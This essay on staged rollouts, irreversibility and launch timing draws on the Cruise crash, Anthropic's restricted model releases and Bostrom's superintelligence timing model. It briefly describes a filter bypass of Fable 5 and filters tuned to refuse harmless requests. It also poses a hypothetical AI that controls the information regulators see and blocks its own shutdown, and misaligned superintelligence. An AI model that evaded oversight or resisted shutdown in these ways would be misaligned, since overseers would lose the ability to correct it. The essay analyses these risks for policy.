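California let Cruise expand in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed it to run cars without safety drivers, and the utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides. A week after the commission's latest approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked the company to scale back. Up to that point, the DMV was using evidence from one stage to adjust the next.

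*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, and it dragged her 20 feet. Contractors in Arizona who monitored the cars seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

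Cruise briefed regulators that day. According to Cruise's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but transmission problems made it hard or impossible for the regulators to see, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24. Luu's notes on the investigators' report include the DMV's complaint that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved again after the impact.

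Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators at the briefings. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the report contained almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then it had replaced many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December.

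The crash revealed, while the fleet was still small, that the car could fail to notice a person trapped underneath it. A limited release is meant to produce this kind of information. The DMV also had the power to withdraw the permit and used it. But it depended on the company, whose permit was at stake, to explain what had happened. A city could avoid this by requiring companies to send it raw video and vehicle data automatically after any serious crash. It should also punish concealment more heavily than the crash itself, and set stopping thresholds that a safe fleet can stay within, because a company that expects to lose its permit after one honest report has a strong reason not to make it.

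### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

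Unlike the city's pilot, this stage was meant to give defenders time to repair their software before many other companies had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. The delay could therefore make a later release safer even if nobody learned anything new about the model.

The stage was less useful as a test of public release because vetted security teams don't resemble the criminals who might use a public model, whereas a random tenth of a city's traffic resembles the rest. The teams can show what the model can do, but not how well its safeguards would hold up against people determined to get around them. Anthropic acknowledged on June 2 that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of these abilities. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, with filters designed to block dangerous cybersecurity work. To be safe,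 it set the filters to refuse many harmless requests too.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around the filters to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce."

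The episode showed that a company can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own servers. But nobody had agreed in advance on how serious a bypass had to be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later outlined a scale that the company was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would make the June bypass look minor, so governments should help set the scale.

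Independent testing matters for the same reason. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws that would include outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. To judge when such a pause should end, outsiders need to know what test the safeguards have to pass.

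### Who goes first

Suppose the city runs its pilot in one district, home to 100,000 of its million residents, and the fleet does all the driving there. The new fleet would lower the expected risk of death for the district's residents, making them better off than everyone else. The rival fleet would raise that risk from 10 to 14.5 in 100,000 a year, so the district would bear more danger in order for the rest of the city to find out whether the fleet was safe.

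American rules on emergency medical research suggest how a city could treat pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Researchers may test a treatment on unconscious patients without their consent if the patients stand to benefit directly and the risks are reasonable. They must also consult the community, publish their plans and have an independent committee monitor the data. The new fleet's pilot could probably meet those conditions, but the rival's would need safety drivers or another precaution that brought the expected risk down to the ordinary level or lower.

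Choosing the district by lottery would be fairer than choosing the one least likely to complain, which a city might be tempted to do. Manski notes that people already accept random tax audits and jury service, even though these end up treating similar people differently. But Frick's objection to picking victims by lottery would still apply to the rival's pilot.

If the results look good, the people outside the pilot have the stronger complaint. Suppose the new fleet has killed two people after six months. The chance of a flaw has fallen to about 3%, and keeping the release at 10% for the rest of the year would lead to about 21 more expected deaths than widening it immediately. The city would need a specific reason to wait, such as winter roads that the cars haven't driven on yet. A promise to run the pilot for a year isn't reason enough, so the original plan should allow the city to widen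 the release early.

People without access to Mythos Preview were in a better position than patients denied a drug, because when one partner repairs a flaw in widely used software, the repair protects everyone who installs the update. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, even though it left him out. Small organizations that rely on obscure software had more reason to object. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way probably protects the most people, but a small clinic whose records system no partner uses could still be unprepared when attackers get a similar model.

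## Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

A pilot program protects a city only if the city can withdraw the cars when they turn out to be dangerous. Suppose once the new fleet arrives, residents sell their own cars, the bus company closes, and the city has to keep the fleet even if it has the hidden flaw. It may now be better for the city to wait, even though the expected toll is still 66 deaths a year, well below the 100 from human driving.

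### Degrees of irreversibility

A deployment is *locked in* when nobody can reverse it at reasonable cost, or at all. Often reversal is possible but slow and expensive. Suppose the city releases the fleet everywhere and learns after one year whether it is flawed. A flawed fleet causes 30 more deaths a year than human drivers would. Since the chance of a flaw is 20%, each year that withdrawal takes adds 6 expected deaths. Over ten years, the expected toll is 606 deaths if the city can withdraw the cars at once, 636 if withdrawal takes five years, and 660 if the city can't withdraw them at all.

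Other changes cannot be undone at all. Nobody can bring back a person the fleet has killed, or recover every copy of an AI model that strangers have downloaded.

The most serious kind of irreversible change destroys people's ability to correct mistakes in general. For example, an AI system might control the information that regulators see and be able to stop anyone from switching it off. The harm would then include later mistakes that people could otherwise have fixed.

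### A higher bar for a permanent choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. An owner who leaves a valley wild can still build on it next year, but once she builds, she can't get the wild valley back. So if she expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, she should sometimes wait even though building now looks better on average. This is true even if she isn't averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

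The table applies this to the city over ten years. It assumes that the city can't withdraw the fleet after releasing it, and that a year of outside testing would reveal whether the fleet has the flaw.

| Policy | First year | Next nine years | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere now | 66 | 594 | 660 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then choose | 100 | 540 | 640 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 100 | 594 | 694 |

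Delay leads to an expected 34 additional deaths in the first year. But learning whether the fleet is safer than human drivers saves an expected 54 lives, because there is a 20% chance that the fleet would kill 30 more people a year than human drivers do, and the city would then avoid nine years of those extra deaths. Waiting therefore saves an expected 20 lives overall.

The 54 is the *quasi-option value* of waiting, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that financial economists use "option value" to mean the net gain from waiting, which here is 20. A city that adds the 54 to its case for waiting must still subtract the 34. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment, where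 a firm should commit only when deferring the project costs more than the information is worth.

The prospect of learning makes the test for immediate release much stricter. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, releasing now leads to 500 + 800*p* expected deaths over ten years, and waiting a year to learn the truth leads to 550 + 450*p*. Release is better only if

500 + 800*p* < 550 + 450*p*, so *p* < 1/7, or about 14%.

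If no new information were coming, the city should release the fleet whenever *p* was below 62.5%. The experts' estimate of 20% is well below that threshold, but it is too high for the stricter threshold that applies when new information is coming.

However, waiting has such a small advantage that slower learning or an unreliable test can reverse it. If learning the truth takes *n* years, the expected toll of waiting is 600 + 40*n*. That is 660 for 18 months and 680 for two years, so a city that expects a two-year investigation should release the fleet now. Even if a one-year test never rejects a sound fleet, it must catch at least 63% of flawed ones to be worth the delay.

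A longer commitment justifies a longer wait. If the city would be stuck with the fleet for 30 years and nothing else changed, it would be justified in waiting up to four and a half years to find out how safe the fleet is. Waiting is also worth much more if the company uses the time to repair any flaw. In that case, a one-year wait leads to 550 expected deaths over ten years.

### Waiting can close off choices too

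Deaths during the delay are also irreversible. If the fleet is sound, 50 people die in the year of waiting who would otherwise have lived. The calculation counts these deaths in full, but it still favors waiting because the city can still release the fleet next year.

But waiting can also take away the choice to deploy. The company might run out of money, its engineers might leave, or a temporary ban might become impossible to repeal. Suppose there is a chance *c* that the city can never have the fleet if it waits. In that case, human drivers would kill 900 people over the remaining nine years instead of an expected 540, so waiting leads to 640 + 360*c* expected deaths. At *c* = 5.6%, waiting no longer has an advantage. The argument for pausing because deployment is permanent therefore also depends on how likely the pause is to become permanent.

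Precautions can also be hard to reverse. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) mentions the example of pollution control. A country that buys expensive equipment and then learns that the pollution was nearly harmless can't immediately get its money back. A city that signs a 20-year bus contract to avoid depending on driverless cars has a similar problem.

### When better information doesn't call for more caution

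Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 result applies to all-or-nothing choices, or to choices whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a more general test, based on how a slightly larger first step would change later results and how that change depends on what the decision-maker comes to believe. Better information calls for a smaller first step if a graph of the change against her beliefs is concave (bends downward), and a larger one if it bends upward.

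The city's graph bends downward because it is flat until the chance of a flaw reaches 62.5% and then slopes down. If next year's estimate is below 62.5%, the city will release the fleet everywhere anyway, so having released it early makes no difference to later years. Above 62.5%, the city would want human drivers back but couldn't have them, and the loss rises steadily to 30 lives a year when a flaw is certain. Without new information, the city's estimate stays at 20%, where the loss is zero. With perfect information, the city has a 20% chance of learning that there is a flaw, so the expected loss is 6 lives a year, or the same 54 over nine years.

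Gollier and colleagues studied a case where the answer is less clear. A society consumes something that may be toxic, the harm depends on the total consumed over time, and scientists will later learn more about the danger. People can cut back later if the news is bad, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. But future consumption will depend on the news, which makes the future riskier and gives careful people a reason to hold back now.

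Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v(*c*) be how much people value consuming an amount *c*. Economists measure *risk aversion* as −v″/v′ and *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, as −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues show that better science justifies less consumption now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a standard model where risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, the condition is

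γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ < 1.

If γ is above 1, as economists often assume, the prospect of better science justifies consuming more now in this model. This could matter for an AI system whose harm builds up with use, such as a tutoring program that weakens pupils' writing. The value of γ doesn't affect the city's calculation, which simply adds up deaths.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the exceptions to the irreversibility effect. They argue that the effect may hold even when the published conditions for it are not met, and that the cases where it fails are probably unimportant in practice. Even if they are right, the effect only makes the best first step smaller than it would be without the prospect of learning, and that step may still be large.

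### How fast should AI spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched won't be able to switch back. An industry should switch when

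gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that an industry can't switch back. In the main example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so each industry that switches has about a 0.5% chance a year of a disaster it can't escape. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more industries can switch.

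Adoption in this example is slow at first and speeds up later. The technology takes about 40 years to reach every industry if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If it would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

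These numbers depend on an assumption that favors delay. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and pulls ahead by only 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year, so waiting loses almost nothing at first. In the city, by contrast, waiting leads to 34 additional deaths in the first year. A figure of 40 or 60 years is therefore a poor guide for a diagnostic system that could already be saving patients.

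Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms show up only in real use. He argues that lab tests can reveal a drug's direct effects but are less useful when people change their behavior in response to the technology. For example, a short test of a social media algorithm may not reveal the harm it would do once everyone used it.

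In Gans's simplest model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the market that has adopted the technology. If that were true in the city, the city would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would lead to 694 expected deaths. Permanent release everywhere would lead to 660. Even with lock-in, the best choice would be to release the fleet to about 81% of traffic, which would lead to 658.

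A more pessimistic city might also have reason to release some cars. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 65%. The fleet would then kill an expected 102 people a year, so if the city could learn nothing more about the fleet's safety, it should keep its human drivers and accept 1,000 deaths over ten years. If it can learn only by using the fleet, it should let the fleet handle about half of its traffic, even though it couldn't withdraw those cars later. That lowers the expected deaths to about 975, because the city may find out that the fleet is safe enough to expand.

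A city can usually learn more from a real pilot than this model allows. If 10% of traffic were enough to reveal the flaw, a permanent pilot of that size would lead to 642 expected deaths at the original 20% chance of a flaw, almost as good as waiting for a perfect outside test. So before delaying, the city should ask what it will learn in the meantime and how. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's work, makes the same point about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It argues that there is little reason to pause unless people can learn about the harms during that time or are extremely worried about them.

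### A speed limit for developers

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than the public because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

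Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result for the public, whatever the company privately learns and however willing it is to take risks. If a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has good reason to worry, and the public gains from its restraint.

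The city might cap the fleet at 10% of traffic, then raise the cap after a good year. A company that stopped at 5% of traffic would be giving up income, so the city should ask what it had found. The city would also have no reason to abandon the policy later, which matters because companies may ignore a threat they don't believe.

A cap can't help if the company is too cautious, for example if fear of lawsuits keeps it from deploying a fleet that would save lives. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude this case by assuming that companies are at least as willing to take risks as the public is. They also leave open where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them.

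Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a simpler procedure in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that taxing the expected harm wouldn't work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. Their procedure suits the city's one-year test, but only if the city can still end the test.

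### How AI deployments become locked in

People may lose the skills they need to take over from an AI system. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so differences between the patients might explain part of the drop.

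A Norwegian trial suggests that any loss of skill may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unassisted work.

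The Norwegian result is reassuring but far from conclusive. For experienced doctors, it is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Neither study shows what would happen to doctors who trained with AI from the start and never learned to work without it.

Organizations can also lose the staff and equipment they would need to go back. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%. If a hospital reduced its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have to do nearly 80% more readings to return to the old system, even if they had lost none of their skill. People can also build habits around a system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it was clear that the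 models harmed learning.

If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), a later warning or safer version won't remove the copies people already have. A regulator should therefore treat publishing weights as permanent, even if the company's own service is easy to shut down.

Much of the other lock-in is avoidable. The city could keep some buses in storage and pay a reserve of drivers to practice, and a hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI. If these precautions let the city withdraw a flawed fleet within two years of discovering the problem, releasing the fleet now would lead to 618 expected deaths over ten years, compared with 640 from waiting. Unless the reserve is very expensive, releasing the fleet now and paying for the reserve is better than waiting.

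### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

Suppose a bad update to a city's self-driving cars kills 1,000 people in one morning. The deaths can't be undone, but the city can still stop the cars, investigate, punish the company and write better rules. Now suppose another system kills nobody at first, but its operator gains control of the city's crash records and enough influence over its officials to block any investigation. The city is then less able to deal with every later mistake, including ones unrelated to cars.

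We can measure part of this loss in lives. Being able to withdraw the new fleet at once saves an expected 54 lives over ten years. If the city faced 20 similar decisions and could no longer reverse any of them, it would lose an expected 1,080 lives. The true figure could be much higher, because some mistakes would last longer than ten years and nobody can list them all in advance. People may also care about governing themselves even when no lives depend on it.

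A loss of control isn't always worse than a disaster. A city that can't inspect one company's software for a month has lost far less than a city where 1,000 people have died. Anyone who warns that a deployment could end a society's ability to correct its mistakes should explain who would lose which powers, and why nobody could win them back. The same question applies to a ban, because enforcing it might require surveillance and police powers that citizens could find hard to take back. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to correct anything.

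## Deploying superintelligent AI when everyone's life is at stake

A city can survive choosing the wrong driverless fleet, even if it can never get its human drivers back. A superintelligent AI system might kill everyone if it were *misaligned*, meaning it pursued goals its makers didn't intend. It might instead cure most of the diseases that kill people now, so everyone alive is in danger whether or not anyone launches it.

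*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill him, but if it works, he gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

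Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and this restriction has a large effect on his results.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

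(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit is this high because of the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

The limit also depends on age. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A young person with 60 years left would gain from the launch only if the risk were below 25%, while an old person with 8 years left would gain at any risk below 71%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose, so a society that prioritizes the worst off should launch sooner.

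Meeting the 97% condition can't be enough to justify a launch. By the same arithmetic, a machine certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would switch it on. Bostrom presents the condition as a fact about life expectancy under his assumptions, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

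### How long to wait

Waiting may make a launch safer. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research lowers *P* at a rate *r* a year. Let *h* be the background risk, the yearly chance of dying from something else first. The chance of surviving until a launch at time *t* and then surviving the launch is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*).

Waiting a little longer improves the odds of a safe launch at a rate of *rP* a year. But people may die before the launch, which takes away *h*(1 − *P*) a year. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

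*rP* = *h*(1 − *P*), so *P* = *h*/(*r* + *h*).

Suppose *P* starts at 20%, *r* is 20% and *h* is 1%. The launch should wait until *P* has fallen to 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%, which takes ln(4.2)/0.2, or about seven years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 89%, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

Bostrom's own timing model works much the same way, but it counts years of life and sets the background risk at 2.5% a year. The table gives the best waiting time in years according to his formula.

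| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The recommended wait is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The recommended launch can carry a high risk of killing everyone. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after nearly nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

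Bostrom's background risk of 2.5% a year is too high for short waits. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's figure is three times as high because he assumes that people die at a constant rate, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk from a launch starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year, a background risk of 0.8% justifies waiting about eight years instead of three. The right figure would be higher for much longer waits, because today's population would be getting older.

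### Discounting and quality of life

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount future years at 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for less against the danger of dying soon. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to 15.

Discounting instead shortens the best wait if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the improvement. If life would be twice as good, the best wait is about eight and a half years without discounting and under six years with a 3% discount rate.

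People may also value their first extra decades more than their tenth extra century. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics to account for this, and the adjustment lengthens the waits without changing the overall pattern.

He rejects the stronger view that people gain little from living past about 70, which would justify much longer waits. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely. Even so, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

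### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It can be worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner.

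This advice assumes that a powerful system is fairly safe until its developers release it. But developers use their own models for work such as writing software and doing research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers some kinds of misalignment less likely to cause catastrophic harm through use outside the company than through use inside it. A pause before release wouldn't protect anyone from harm caused by internal use. Developing the system quickly also leaves less time to prepare for the pause.

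In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it as they make it safer. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe, so one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. These tests are good at exposing extremely dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing between dangerous systems with similar risks. If the risk stayed the same, a system with a 10% risk would be only 1.8 times as likely as one with a 20% risk to pass five tests in a row. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan to launch or wait depending on the results, instead of fixing a date.

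He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Faster computers and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A short pause could also become permanent if each generation of leaders found its own reasons to delay.

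Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause for extra safety work while it is ahead, because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months. A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement, which would bring a greater danger of permanent bans and oppressive enforcement.

### Does faster progress make the long run safer?

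Bostrom's model concerns a single launch, but technology can also endanger people for as long as they live with it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish between *state risk*, which comes from having dangerous technology, and *transition risk*, which comes from developing it. A stockpile of nuclear weapons creates state risk every year. If further progress would eventually make the world safe, moving faster reduces the time spent in danger.

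The effect of speed on transition risk is less clear. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the danger per year by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each stage, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1).

- **If ζ = 0,** speed doesn't affect the yearly danger, and doubling the speed halves the total risk.
- **If ζ = 1,** each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, and speed makes no difference to the total.
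- **If ζ = 2,** hurrying makes each step more dangerous, and doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

The economist Charles Jones's 2024 model of AI belongs to the middle case. Jones mainly asks how long a society should run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, whereas Bostrom asks when to start one. At 1% a year, the total risk is about 10% after ten years and 33% after forty. According to Bostrom, Jones's answer depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth, and society should accept much more risk if the AI also helps people live longer.

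Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so danger may rise and then fall as technology advances. They conclude that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster progress. But this conclusion depends on fairly sensible policy and on progress speeding up in all areas. In one of their examples, safety improves at its own pace, and speeding up everything else makes a catastrophe certain. That example seems closer to the worry about superintelligence, because researchers may need a certain number of years to learn how to control such a system, and building it sooner would give them less time.

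### Future generations

Under the simple timing rule, the best time to deploy also depends heavily on which people are counted. A 2021 model by the researcher Binder has the same form, but its background risk is the risk of human extinction, which is far lower than each person's risk of dying. In the table, *P* starts at 20% and *r* is 20%.

| What the background risk measures | Yearly risk | Launch when *P* falls to | Wait |
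|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 11% | 3 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, current rate | 0.8% | 3.8% | 8 years |
| Human extinction from other causes, a guess | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18 years |
| Human extinction from natural disasters only | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 174,000 | 52 years |

The last row uses an upper limit on natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. Under this rule, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever. However, the longer waits assume that safety research keeps succeeding for decades and that the pause holds.

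In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects to Bostrom's focus on people now alive, especially because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves other perspectives for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then deny that he recommends it. A philosopher can reasonably work out what one moral view implies without endorsing it, but a minister who hears only that a 97% risk can be worth taking will be badly misled.

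Giving even modest weight to future generations can justify a much longer wait before launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that people now alive who care only about themselves should launch after about 3 years, at a risk of 10%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 11 years and launch at a risk below 2%.

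Some people doubt that concern for the future supports delay. They argue that if AI systems replaced humans, they might build a flourishing civilization, so preferring a human future could be mere favoritism toward our own species. This argument works only if the AI systems' lives would matter morally and they would want a future worth having, and nobody knows whether either is true. It also doesn't account for the harm to the people they would kill.

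The argument for some delay doesn't depend on future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, people now alive have a selfish reason to wait about eight years. Future generations matter more to the decision once the risk is below about 4%, because people who cared only about their own survival would then launch, while humanity as a whole might still gain from waiting.

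### Preferences and consent

Bostrom measures what people would gain in years and quality of life, which may differ from what they want. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. They may want their children to grow up, or their culture to continue, more than they want extra centuries.

Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His argument leaves out the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

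Häggström also criticizes Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery analogy supports Häggström here, because a surgeon also needs the patient's consent.

The demand for consent is harder to apply to a whole species. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk never agreed to a delay, and a majority vote could take away her only chance of survival. Requiring consent to launch but not to wait favors the status quo. This is partly justified, because most people can reconsider a delay next year, while extinction is permanent. But it would be fairer to also ask people how long the delay should be.

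Also, no government could hold a worldwide vote. National legislatures and an international treaty are the closest substitutes, but many people live in countries where they have little say in either. Even a perfectly run vote would produce informed consent only if voters had a reasonable idea of the risk.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The timing rule can look more precise than it is. Under the rule, with *r* at 20% and *h* at 1%, an expert who thinks *P* is 5% should wait about three months, while one who thinks it is 50% should wait nearly 12 years. If they learned that safety was improving by only 1% a year, both should launch immediately.

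This last result is especially hard to accept. If safety research is going that badly, a sensible society would look for a better approach before taking a 50% chance of extinction. The rule excludes that option because it treats the rate of progress as fixed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in his November 2026 essay that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully companies build and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

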